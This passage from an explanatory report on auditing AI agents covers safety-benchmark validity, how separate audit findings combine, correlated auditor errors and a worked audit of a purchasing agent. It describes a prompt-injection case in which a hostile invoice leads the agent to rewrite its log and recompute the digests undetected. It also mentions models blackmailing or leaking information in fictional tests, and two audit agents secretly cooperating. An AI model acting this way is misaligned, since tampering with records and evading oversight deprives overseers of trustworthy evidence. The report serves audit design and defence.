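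Wang and colleagues did find one strong relationship. AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test, after adjustment for general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is evidence of convergent validity, but not that either test measures safety in general. The estimate comes from 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97.

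Capability did not correlate consistently with the other scores either. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests were better at completing customer service tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44 for 21 models and weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40. Whether more capable models looked safer or more dangerous in this study therefore depended on the test and the models included.

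### A good score for always answering "unsafe"

Sometimes a score fails before anyone compares it with another. R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe, a share π of 0.527. Its main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's "unsafe" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading the record. It catches every unsafe record, so R is 1. Its answers are right whenever the record happens to be unsafe, so P is π. Therefore

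F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702. The problem gets worse as the share of unsafe records rises. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the program would score 0.947.

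Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of harmless records that it clears. The program catches 100% of the unsafe records but clears 0% of the harmless ones, so it scores 50%, no better than a coin toss.

The choice of score also changes the correlations. R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly judged harmless, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only +0.16. Whether R-Judge appears to measure mostly capability therefore depends on which score is used.

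### What a correlation can justify

Two properties can be highly correlated and still be distinct. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.89. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 15% of the models in the top half on one test would be in the bottom half on the other. An auditor usually has to judge one particular system, and can't tell whether it is among that 15% without running the second test. A correlation also doesn't show a causal effect, so even if larger models resisted jailbreaks better, switching to a larger model might not make the purchasing agent more secure.

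A low correlation has several possible causes, one of which is noise in the tests. If the reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between the properties they measure would appear to be only 0.4. Tests that nearly every model passes are especially prone to this problem, because a few lucky or unlucky answers decide how the models rank. Stewart and colleagues found that models passed between 92% and 94% of the items in three well-known sets of harmful requests. But this kind of noise probably doesn't explain why the agent benchmarks disagree. Wang and colleagues split each of the three main agent benchmarks in half, and the two halves of each ranked the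 models almost identically.

Small samples are a more likely problem there. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anything from useless to very good. The number of models can also overstate the amount of evidence. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and point out that many are modified copies of a few originals. A hundred versions of Llama provide much less evidence than a hundred models built from scratch by different companies.

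Tests of one concept may also correlate weakly because the concept has several parts. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five signs, and a weak correlation between two of them wouldn't make either a bad measure. Desai and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that a concept such as bias may cover several largely unrelated kinds of behaviour. Somebody has to read the questions and decide what each one measures to tell whether the concept has several parts or the test is bad.

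Even a correlation of zero would not show that auditors can assess two properties separately, because the evidence for one could still depend on the other. For example, if runtime security is too weak to stop agents from tampering with a capability score, that score is unreliable whether or not more capable models tend to be more secure.

### Openness and compliance evidence

These correlations are all between measures of how models behave, so they don't show whether models with public weights are more or less secure than others, or whether companies with complete records build safer systems.

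The closest evidence on openness comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues point out that in all three editions, the highest-scoring company had released its main model openly. But this compares two forms of disclosure, and neither measures how a model behaves.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models, six with open weights, on capability, robustness, transparency and auditability. Capability scores were close together, while safety and governance scores varied more. The 70 figures come from different tests and company documents, and 13 are estimates, so the comparison illustrates how such evidence might be reported but can't establish a correlation.

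*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) scores 39 models for use in German public administration, both on tasks such as summarising documents and on their providers' transparency. Such data could show whether more transparent providers tend to have better-performing models. A study of compliance evidence would be harder, because somebody would first have to grade many companies' private records by the same standard.

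Either study would also need many companies. Testing more models from the same company would add little, since a company's models largely share the same disclosure policies and record-keeping. The latest transparency index scored 13 companies. With 13 independent observations, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation were about 0.7 or more. For the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85 companies, far more than currently build frontier models.

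## Can separate findings be added up?

Suppose the manufacturing company hires four auditors, one for each property, and all four report that the purchasing agent meets the company's requirements. Before concluding that the agent is safe to use, the managers need to know how likely all four findings are to be right, whether parts that are safe separately stay safe together, and whether the auditors could all have missed the same fault.

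### The chance that every finding is right

If each finding is 95% likely to be right and the auditors' errors are unrelated, the chance that all four are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The errors may well be related, for example because all four auditors read the same log. But whatever the relation, the chance lies between 0.80 and 0.95. It can't be higher than 0.95, because all four findings can't be right more often than any one of them is. It can't be lower than 0.80, because each finding is wrong 5% of the time, so at least one is wrong at most 4 × 5% = 20% of the time. In general, if finding i is right with probability pᵢ,

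1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(all n are right) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

Both limits can occur. In 100 audits of this kind, each of the four findings would be wrong about five times. If the errors always fell in different audits, 80 audits would be free of errors. If they always fell in the same five audits, 95 would be.

The lower limit is useful because it holds however the errors are related. A company that wants to be at least 95% sure of all four findings can require 98.75% on each. With 20 findings at 95% each, the lower limit falls to zero, and if the errors are unrelated, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. A long audit report of fairly reliable findings therefore probably contains a mistake.

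The calculation changes when one finding relies on another. If an agent isn't capable of carrying out an attack, a low attack success rate doesn't show that it resists attacks. The security auditor may therefore be 95% sure of the security finding only on the assumption that the capability finding is right. If the capability finding is also 95% likely to be right, the probability that both are right is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The probability that the security finding is right is then between 90% and 95%, depending on how likely it is to be right when the capability finding is wrong. A manager who sees "95%" in the security report needs to know whether that figure allows for mistakes in the capability report.

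These limits also apply only to what the auditors examined. The chance of harm is at most

P(at least one finding is wrong) + P(harm occurs although every finding is right)

The four findings limit the first term to 20% or less, but not the second. For example, the agent might pay every invoice weeks before it is due and leave the company without enough cash for wages. It would have read the invoices accurately, resisted attack, stayed below its payment limit and recorded everything. All four findings could be right, because none of them covered the timing of payments.

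### Two harmless abilities that combine

Parts that have each been correctly found safe may be dangerous when combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with an example that needs only two abilities and one forbidden outcome.

The proof starts with a set of abilities, A, and rules for which combinations of abilities make something else possible. The closure of A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach by applying those rules until they add nothing new. If F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F.

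For the purchasing agent, let u be the ability to read suppliers' bank details, v the ability to send email to any address, and f the disclosure of bank details to a stranger. The only rule is that u and v together make f possible, and f is the only forbidden outcome. Then

cl({u}) = {u}

cl({v}) = {v}

cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

The sets {u} and {v} are each safe, but their combination is not, which completes the proof. One auditor could test the agent's access to the supplier register with the mailbox disconnected, and another could test the mailbox with the register disconnected. Both would correctly report that the agent can't leak bank details by email.

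The problem arises only because the rule needs two abilities at once. If every rule needed just one, anything the combined system could do would trace back, step by step, to a single ability in one of its parts. That part could do the same thing alone, so a separate test could find it.

To see how common joint dependencies are, Spera analysed 900 task records from two public datasets for AI agents. In 42.6% of them, at least one step depended on two or more other steps (47.4% in one dataset and 36.5% in the other). The same automated procedure processed both datasets, and people checked a tenth of the records by hand. Spera had yet to repeat the analysis on two further datasets. Most such dependencies are probably harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a travel-booking program needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The 42.6% figure therefore measures how often the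 conditions for the problem exist, not how often they lead to harm.

Spera has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, and so has an interest in persuading companies they need them, but anyone can check the three-line proof. Spera also acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied for decades how people can combine permissions to gain others they shouldn't have. The application to AI agents is new.

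The theorem assumes, as a simplification, that adding an ability can never make a system safer, so it can't represent a safeguard such as the payment check, which reduces what the rest of the system can do. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep the risk low even when the underlying model has worrying abilities. Combining separate findings can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, because two safe parts can form an unsafe system and a model that fails its tests can be part of a safe one.

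Software engineers have long had this problem with updates. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes how changes to an agent's harness, the software around its model, can pass their tests individually but interact to make the system unsafe. Suppose one update lets the purchasing agent open links in invoices, and another lets it correct suppliers' bank details. Each passes its tests on a version without the other. With both installed, the agent could follow instructions on a hostile web page to replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, since 20 optional updates have 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

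### Parts that state what they need

Spera concludes that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee about the whole system, "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". That is true if each check shows only that a component is safe. But in assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers also state what the component needs from the rest of the system to be safe, then check whether the other components provide it.

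*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies it to the tool calls of AI agents. A contract has an assumption, which describes what a component's surroundings must supply, and a guarantee, which describes what the component will do if they supply it. The part of the purchasing agent that reads the supplier register might have this contract:

- Assumption: the mailbox never sends bank details.
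- Guarantee: bank details from the register stay inside the company.

If the mailbox's contract guarantees only that it will deliver any message to any address, an auditor can see from the two contracts that the register's assumption is not met, without connecting the two parts and waiting for a leak. If the company installs a mailbox that blocks every message containing bank details, the assumption holds. If auditors have established that the mailbox meets its guarantee, that this guarantee satisfies the register's assumption, and that the register meets its own guarantee whenever its assumption holds, then the register's guarantee follows. One auditor can check the mailbox and another the register, as long as someone compares the contracts.

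This reasoning can fail when two parts rely on each other. Suppose two night guards are responsible for one door each, and each promises only to lock their own door once the other has locked theirs. Both can keep their promises while both doors stay open all night. To avoid this circularity, engineers have to establish one guarantee without relying on the other, or show that each holds at every step as long as both held at the step before.

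Programmers already use contracts to check software too large to analyse in one piece. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), AI agents help write a contract for each function, and a conventional tool checks each function against its contract. If the tool finds a failure that could not happen in the real program, the agents refine the contract and pass the change to connected functions. The method found confirmed defects in heavily tested code, including drivers too complex to check whole. Its proofs are bounded, meaning they cover a program's behaviour only up to a set limit.

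Contracts suit functions, which have precise inputs and outputs. Nobody can write down everything a language model will do with an unfamiliar invoice, so contracts work better for the tools and checks around the model. *Soteria* (2026), a system for enforcing safety rules on agents, uses rules about the order of tool calls, such as one that requires an agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. A program can enforce this rule without predicting what the model will write.

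Spera argues that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed combination of parts against a property chosen beforehand, while the new method covers a system whose abilities grow. This difference matters for an agent that can acquire tools while running, since every new tool may break an assumption in an existing contract. It matters less for the purchasing agent, whose tools change only when the company changes them.

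### Who lists the forbidden outcomes

Both methods need someone to decide what must not happen. Spera's theorem takes the forbidden set F as given, and *Soteria* takes its safety rules as input. If F is empty, every system counts as safe. If the manufacturing company forbids only unapproved payments, an agent that can read bank details and email them to strangers still passes.

Once the rules and the forbidden outcomes are written down, a computer can quickly work out whether a given set of abilities leads to any of those outcomes. Writing a complete list of forbidden outcomes is the difficult part. Laws, company policies and past incidents provide some entries, but an auditor who accepts the company's list unchanged can confirm only that the company has prevented the harms it thought of. The auditor should therefore also ask people who would notice other harms, such as suppliers and the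 staff who manage the company's cash, and state in the report who supplied the list.

Even a complete list may not translate into rules a program can enforce. The mailbox might block every message containing an account number in digits, but the agent could send the number spelled out in words. The mailbox would meet its specification, and the bank details would still leave the company.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns enforceable limits on what AI agents can do, describes a payment that the system records as within budget although the service has charged additional fees. It proposes building up a deployment's assumptions by combining the guarantees that come with each software module. The parties then decide which of the remaining assumptions they accept, who is responsible for them, and what happens if they fail. Under this approach, someone at the manufacturing company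 would have to take responsibility for every condition that none of the four audits checked.

### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

An abstraction error, judging the whole from one part, can occur even when the finding about the part is entirely correct. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways it can arise, which the table illustrates with invented examples:

| Cause | Correct finding | Wrong conclusion |
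|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The developer's public model has strong safeguards. | All its models do, including an internal one with wider permissions. |
| Configuration drift | The purchasing agent resisted attack in March. | It still does in June, after staff loosened the filter. |
| Non-compositional safety and security | The register reader and the mailbox are each harmless. | An agent with both is harmless. |
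| Boundary mismatch | Attackers can't get past the safeguards on the developer's public service. | They can't misuse the model, although they could steal its weights and run it without the safeguards. |

Contracts can help with configuration drift, because an auditor can make a finding conditional on the filter's settings and withdraw it when they change. Comparing contracts can also reveal some dangerous combinations, but it won't reveal an internal model that nobody told the auditor about. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a developer uses its computing hardware and who makes decisions about safety, as well as the models. For example, a lot of computing power with no declared use might lead an auditor to an unannounced model.

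Brundage and colleagues argue that abstraction errors are not rare, but they rely mainly on reasoning and examples rather than a count of audits that went wrong. The strongest evidence concerns security boundaries. Thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers.

### When two auditors miss the same fault

A company that doubts an audit can hire a second auditor to look for faults the first one missed. This helps less if the two auditors tend to miss the same faults. When both miss a fault for the same reason, the miss is called a common-cause failure.

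Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that auditors A and B miss a fault. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p_A × p_B. If their misses have a correlation ρ, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives the probability as

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two misses is P(both miss) − p_A p_B, and the correlation is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p_A(1 − p_A)) and √(p_B(1 − p_B)). Multiplying ρ by the standard deviations and adding p_A p_B gives the formula. If each auditor misses 20% of faults, it reduces to 0.04 + 0.16ρ:

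| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss the fault | Chance that at least one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With a correlation of 1, the second auditor adds nothing.

Correlated errors have the opposite effect when the auditors assess different properties. If two findings are each wrong 20% of the time, the chance that both are right rises from 64% with independent errors to 80% with perfectly correlated ones. Four auditors who use the same tools are therefore more likely to produce a combined report with no mistakes, but they are also more likely to all be wrong together and less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

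Hiring more auditors helps less and less if their misses are correlated. Suppose n equally reliable auditors each miss a fault with probability p, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the share of auditors who miss it is p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For a number n_eff of unrelated auditors, it would be p(1 − p)/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of auditors:

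n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8 uncorrelated ones by this measure, and adding more auditors never raises that figure above two.

### Programs that fail together

Working separately doesn't ensure that people make different mistakes. Some safety-critical systems run several programs written by different teams and take a majority vote, in the hope that the programs won't fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for the same anti-missile problem without discussing it with each other, then ran each program on one million test cases.

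All but four of the programs gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were unrelated. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as overlooking one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Drawing students from two universities didn't prevent this, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both.

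Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one problem and showed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 48 working programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many programs contained the same mistake, using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

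Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed an average of 387 tests, while voting groups of three failed an average of 131. But one program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Of the 48 programs, 27 had no failures, and a company that could identify one of those could use it alone.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was only 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

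Judging is closer to auditing than programming is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 unrelated judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, so a company that treated their agreement as near certainty would be overconfident.

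This study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Those people often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. The models were also judging sentences rather than looking for faults in an AI system. The study is good evidence that models from different companies can share mistakes, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the correlation of 0.39 would hold in an audit.

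The correlation between pairs of auditors does not determine how often a larger group will miss a fault. *Who Audits Whom* compares two mathematical models in which each auditor misses 10% of faults and every pair has a correlation of about 0.44. A group of nine misses 4.6% of faults in the model where some faults are invisible to every auditor, but 0.9% in the model where some faults are just harder to find than others. Telling which model is closer to the truth would require experiments with three or more auditors.

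### Grading the auditor's independence

Freedom from the audited company's money and control doesn't prevent two systems from failing for the same technical reason. *Who Audits Whom* therefore grades auditor independence from 0 to 3 on three axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who controls and pays the auditor | The agent or its operators review their own work | An outside party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
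| Substrate | Which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | No shared trained components, and a separate route to the data |
| Evidence | Who could falsify the evidence without detection | The agent, because the evidence is its own account | Not even the provider, unless someone breaks the protected hardware that produces the records |

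If a developer won't disclose which components its system uses, the substrate grade can't be higher than 1. The evidence axis measures the integrity of records, not how much they cover, so an auditor can have grade 3 evidence about only half of the payments.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor for the purchasing agent (grade 3), but the auditor uses the agent's own model to look for faults (grade 0) and relies on the agent's account of its actions (grade 0). The overall grade is 0. The reason for this weakest-link rule is that anyone seeking an undeserved pass will attack whatever is weakest. A company that controls the auditor can get a false report despite accurate evidence, and one that can rewrite the evidence may deceive an honest auditor.

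The rule is cautious, but it can rank audits in the wrong order because grade 2 for an auditor's finances may not protect as well as grade 2 for its evidence. In the paper's numerical model, an audit graded 2 on all three axes detects and reports at least 45.8% of the faults of any kind that the system had missed. An internal team with grade 1 for its principal and 3 on the other axes detects and reports at least 51.6%, despite its lower overall grade. An audit report should therefore give all three grades, not just the lowest.

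The model's most striking result concerns an internal audit team that checks a procurement agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The second agent's work leads to a report of only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, for the kinds of fault that leave a trace in those logs. This figure depends on three assumptions:

- Each agent misses 10% of faults.
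- A shared cause accounts for 90% of those misses.
- The team reports 60% of the faults that its agent finds.

The shared cause makes both agents miss 9% of all faults. For each agent to miss 10% in total, it must miss about 1.1% of the remaining 91% for reasons of its own. Both agents then miss

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901

of all faults. The second agent therefore misses 90.1% of what the first one missed and catches 9.9%. Since the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, the result is 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%.

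These figures are assumptions, not measurements. With a shared-cause share between 80% and 95% and a reporting rate between 40% and 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. It excludes anything the human auditors would find themselves. Two of the model's four kinds of fault, an operator rewriting the log and secret cooperation between the two agents, are never detected, whatever percentages are chosen, because the model assumes that such faults leave no trace unless the records are tamper-evident. The model illustrates how a second check can add very little, but it provides no evidence of how often real audits fail.

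Changing the auditor's model can reduce the overlap, though Kohli's results suggest that some will remain. An auditor can reduce it further by comparing the agent's payments with the bank statement using an ordinary program, which doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. But a person can also introduce the same mistake twice. If one employee wrote both the payment check and the auditor's comparison program and forgot about currencies, both programs will treat 4,900 pounds as less than 5,000 euros.

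## How to design an audit when the properties depend on each other

Auditing all four properties usually takes several specialists, and how a company organises their work affects which dependences between the properties they will notice.

### Three designs

The manufacturing company could hire four specialists who each choose their own scope and report separately, hire one team to examine everything together, or stage the work. In a staged audit, specialists still work separately, but they follow an agreed order and use shared terms. For each finding, the specialist states what they assumed about the other findings, and a coordinator checks those assumptions. This applies assume-guarantee reasoning to the audit itself.

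| | Separate audits | One integrated audit | Staged audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest at first, but mismatches can force repeats | Highest, because the whole team stays throughout | A little more than separate audits |
| Expertise | One specialist per audit | A team that covers every field | Specialists and a coordinator |
| Existing certificates | Easy to reuse, even where they don't fit | Hard to reuse, because the team wants its own evidence | Reusable if their scope and assumptions match |
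| Dependences it misses | Any that cross from one audit to another | Any that the whole team overlooks | Any that nobody wrote down and no joint test reveals |

An integrated team is hard to staff. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise subcontract or form consortia. An integrated team can also have a common-cause failure, since people who plan their work together may all overlook the same thing.

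Some invented figures illustrate how much work each design might take. Four specialists working separately for ten days each would use 40 person-days. Staging their work might add four days for agreeing terms and tracking assumptions and six for joint tests, for a total of 50. An integrated team of four working for 20 days would use 80. If resolving a mismatch between separate reports takes another 30 days, and staging prevents the mismatch, staged audits take less work on average than separate ones when the chance of a mismatch is above one in three. Staging would be worthwhile at a lower chance if the mismatch also did damage before someone discovered it.

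Separate audits are good enough when a customer needs only one finding, such as whether a licence allows commercial use. An integrated audit makes the most sense after a serious incident, when nobody yet knows which assumption failed. For most systems with several parts and suppliers, staged audits are the best compromise.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Some audit modules are already sold together. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, audits and insurance for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

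Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, explains that the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent every quarter. According to Schellman, AIUC runs these tests, which use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report.

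For the purchasing agent, SOC 2 could supply much of the evidence on compliance, and AIUC-1 much of the evidence on runtime security, since the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists safeguards against prompt injection among the things AIUC-1 assesses. AIUC-1's six principles are security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. They don't include openness or the most a model could do with better elicitation, so a company that needs findings on those would have to arrange separate assessments.

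The two parts can be combined only if they cover the same system. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent to certify and with which tools. The manufacturing company could describe its whole payment process for SOC 2 but submit only the part that reads invoices for AIUC-1. Both documents would be accurate, but a customer who read both still wouldn't know whether a hostile invoice could trigger a payment.

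The criteria are also changing. The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It has also proposed updating the criteria for how a company describes the system under examination, where a reader would look for the system boundary (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). AIUC-1 changes every quarter, according to Sensiba, another firm that audits against it. Two certificates issued three months apart may therefore be based on different rules, so a report that relies on either should name the edition.

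Reusing certificates can still save work. Sensiba presents AIUC-1 as a way to put frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 into practice, so a company that already has an ISO certificate should have many of the necessary policies. But an ISO certificate can't replace an attack test, and the auditor has to check that the certificate covers the department that runs the agent.

AIUC also has several roles. It accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. It loses money when an agent it insures causes harm, which gives it a reason to test strictly. But it earns money from certification, which gives it a reason not to turn customers away. Desai, whose firm benefits from the scheme too, calls the pairing promising but adds that better methods alone can't guarantee credible results.

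### The order of work

In a staged audit, one step should come before another if nobody could interpret the later result without the earlier one. Applied to the four properties, this rule gives the following order:

1. Fix the terms and the system boundary. Every later finding uses them, so changing them late could affect the whole audit.
2. Confirm which version the auditors are testing, whether anyone could alter the records, and whether the test environment is secure. Good tests of the wrong version are no use.
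3. Settle access. Once the auditors know what is running, they can ask for the material each claim requires and drop any claim they won't be able to check.
4. Measure capability.
5. Work out which duties follow. Some rules require more security from more capable systems.
6. Test runtime security. The duties set the pass mark, and the capability result helps to show whether a failed attack reflects resistance or inability.
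7. Judge compliance. The attack tests provide some of the evidence that the controls work.
8. Run joint tests with all the parts connected, to look for failures that no single audit could have produced.

An assessor can evaluate openness at any time after the first step, because they only need to know which version the published files and licence cover.

The capability and security assessments also depend on each other. A capability score is credible only if the test environment is secure, but a security result is hard to interpret without a capability score. Auditors can resolve this by splitting the security work. They check the test environment in step 2, before they measure capability, and test the finished system in step 6.

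Auditors sometimes have to return to earlier steps. If the developer refuses access, they have to go back to step 1 and narrow their claims. If an attacker in step 6 gets the agent to do something the capability testers thought it couldn't do, the auditors have to repeat steps 4 and 5, and the system may then need to meet a higher security standard. Any repair changes the system, so the auditors have to identify the new version and repeat the tests that the repair could affect. They should also check the version again at the end, in case someone replaced the model during the audit.

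### The purchasing agent's audit

Suppose the auditors examine the purchasing agent in October. The old filter held back too many genuine invoices, and the company has replaced it with a more accurate one. All the results below are invented.

| Step | Result | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Terms and boundary | The agent includes the model, its instructions, the filter, the register, the mailbox, the payment check and the log. Refunds are outside the boundary. | None |
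| 2a. Version | The hosted model gives the same answers to 500 stored questions as it did a week earlier, apart from normal variation. | 1 |
| 2b. Log | All the digests match, and no employee can edit an entry. | 1 |
| 2c. Test environment | The agent has no route to the answers or the grading program. | 1 |
| 3. Access | The developer allows queries but withholds the weights. The company opens its own systems and lets the auditors question staff. | 1, 2a |
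| 4. Capability | The agent processes 470 of 500 invoices correctly (94%) and completes 27 of 40 trial purchases unaided. | 1, 2a, 2c, 3 |
| 5. Duties | Company policy requires the harder attack tests, with a limit of 2% instead of 5%. | 1, 4 |
| 6. Runtime security | Attackers who adapt their methods succeed with 3 of 400 hostile invoices (0.75%). | 1, 2a, 2c, 4, 5 |
| 7. Compliance | The log shows prior approval for all 150 payments above 5,000 euros from July to September. | 1, 2b, 5, 6 |
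| 8. Joint tests | A hostile invoice gets the agent to rewrite the log unnoticed. | 1, 2a, 2c |

The auditors have to revise their scope during the access step. Without the weights, they can't look inside the model for a planted fault, so they remove that claim. Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. In this audit, an accounts clerk mentions that the agent also writes a monthly spending report with an export tool. The company's diagram doesn't show this tool, so the auditors return to step 1 and add it.

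In step 4, the accuracy of 94% meets the company's requirement of 90%. Nobody had asked the agent to buy anything by itself, but the trial purchases matter because the policy sets harder attack tests for any agent that can. If the auditors had measured only how well it reads invoices, they would have applied the 5% limit.

Before the attacks in step 6, the testers give the agent the same tasks through legitimate instructions, and it completes 48 of 50. The low attack success rate is therefore unlikely to result from an inability to do the tasks, and the agent passes.

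The joint test then invalidates part of this work. The security testers had disconnected the log from their copy of the system to protect their own records. When the auditors connect everything, a hostile invoice contains an instruction for the agent to "correct" the payment history in its monthly report. The export tool saves reports on the same server as the log. The agent replaces the log file and recalculates every digest, and because nobody outside the company kept a copy of the latest digest, the altered log looks consistent.

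The auditors had established that no employee could edit the log, but hadn't asked whether the agent could. Finding 2b is therefore void, and so is Finding 7, which depends on it. The company may well have approved all 150 payments, but the log is no longer reliable evidence of that. Findings 4 and 5 still stand, because the auditors kept those results on their own computers. The figure of 3 in 400 is still correct for attacks on payments and supplier data, but the auditors withdraw the overall security pass until they have tested attacks on the log.

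Moving the log to another server protects only future entries. For July to September, the auditors need evidence that the agent had no way to alter. The bank statement confirms the 150 payments but doesn't show who approved them. The company's outside mail provider has dated approval emails for 147 of them. Staff remember approving the other three by telephone, but the auditors can't confirm this. The compliance verdict therefore changes from "complied" to "147 approved, three undecidable".

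The company moves the log and sends the latest digest to the auditors every day. Because this changes the system, the auditors update the boundary, check the version and repeat the relevant attacks. None of 60 new attempts alters the log, but showing that the success rate is below the 2% limit would take about 150 representative attempts without a success.

### Tracing one finding to another

The "rests on" column let the auditors repeat only part of the audit. If a finding fails, every finding that rests on it, directly or through other findings, lapses. When 2b fails, only finding 7 lapses. If the auditors had instead discovered that they had tested the wrong version, 2a would have failed and findings 3 to 8 would all have lapsed.

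The rule is cautious, since it treats a finding as unsupported even if other evidence would have been enough to support it. It also works only if the auditors have recorded the dependencies. For example, nobody had listed "the agent can't write to the log server" as an assumption, and only a joint test revealed it.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Desai adds that executives need to know who performed the assessment, whether those people had the right expertise, and what they excluded. To let a reader trace the dependences as well, each finding could have an entry like this one for the original compliance verdict:

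| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff approved all 150 payments above 5,000 euros from July to September before the agent made them. |
| Evidence | The auditors checked every large payment in the log. |
| Taken on trust | The company supplied the list of people who may approve payments. |
| Rests on | Findings 1, 2b, 5 and 6 |
| Lapses if | Someone shows that the log could have been altered. |

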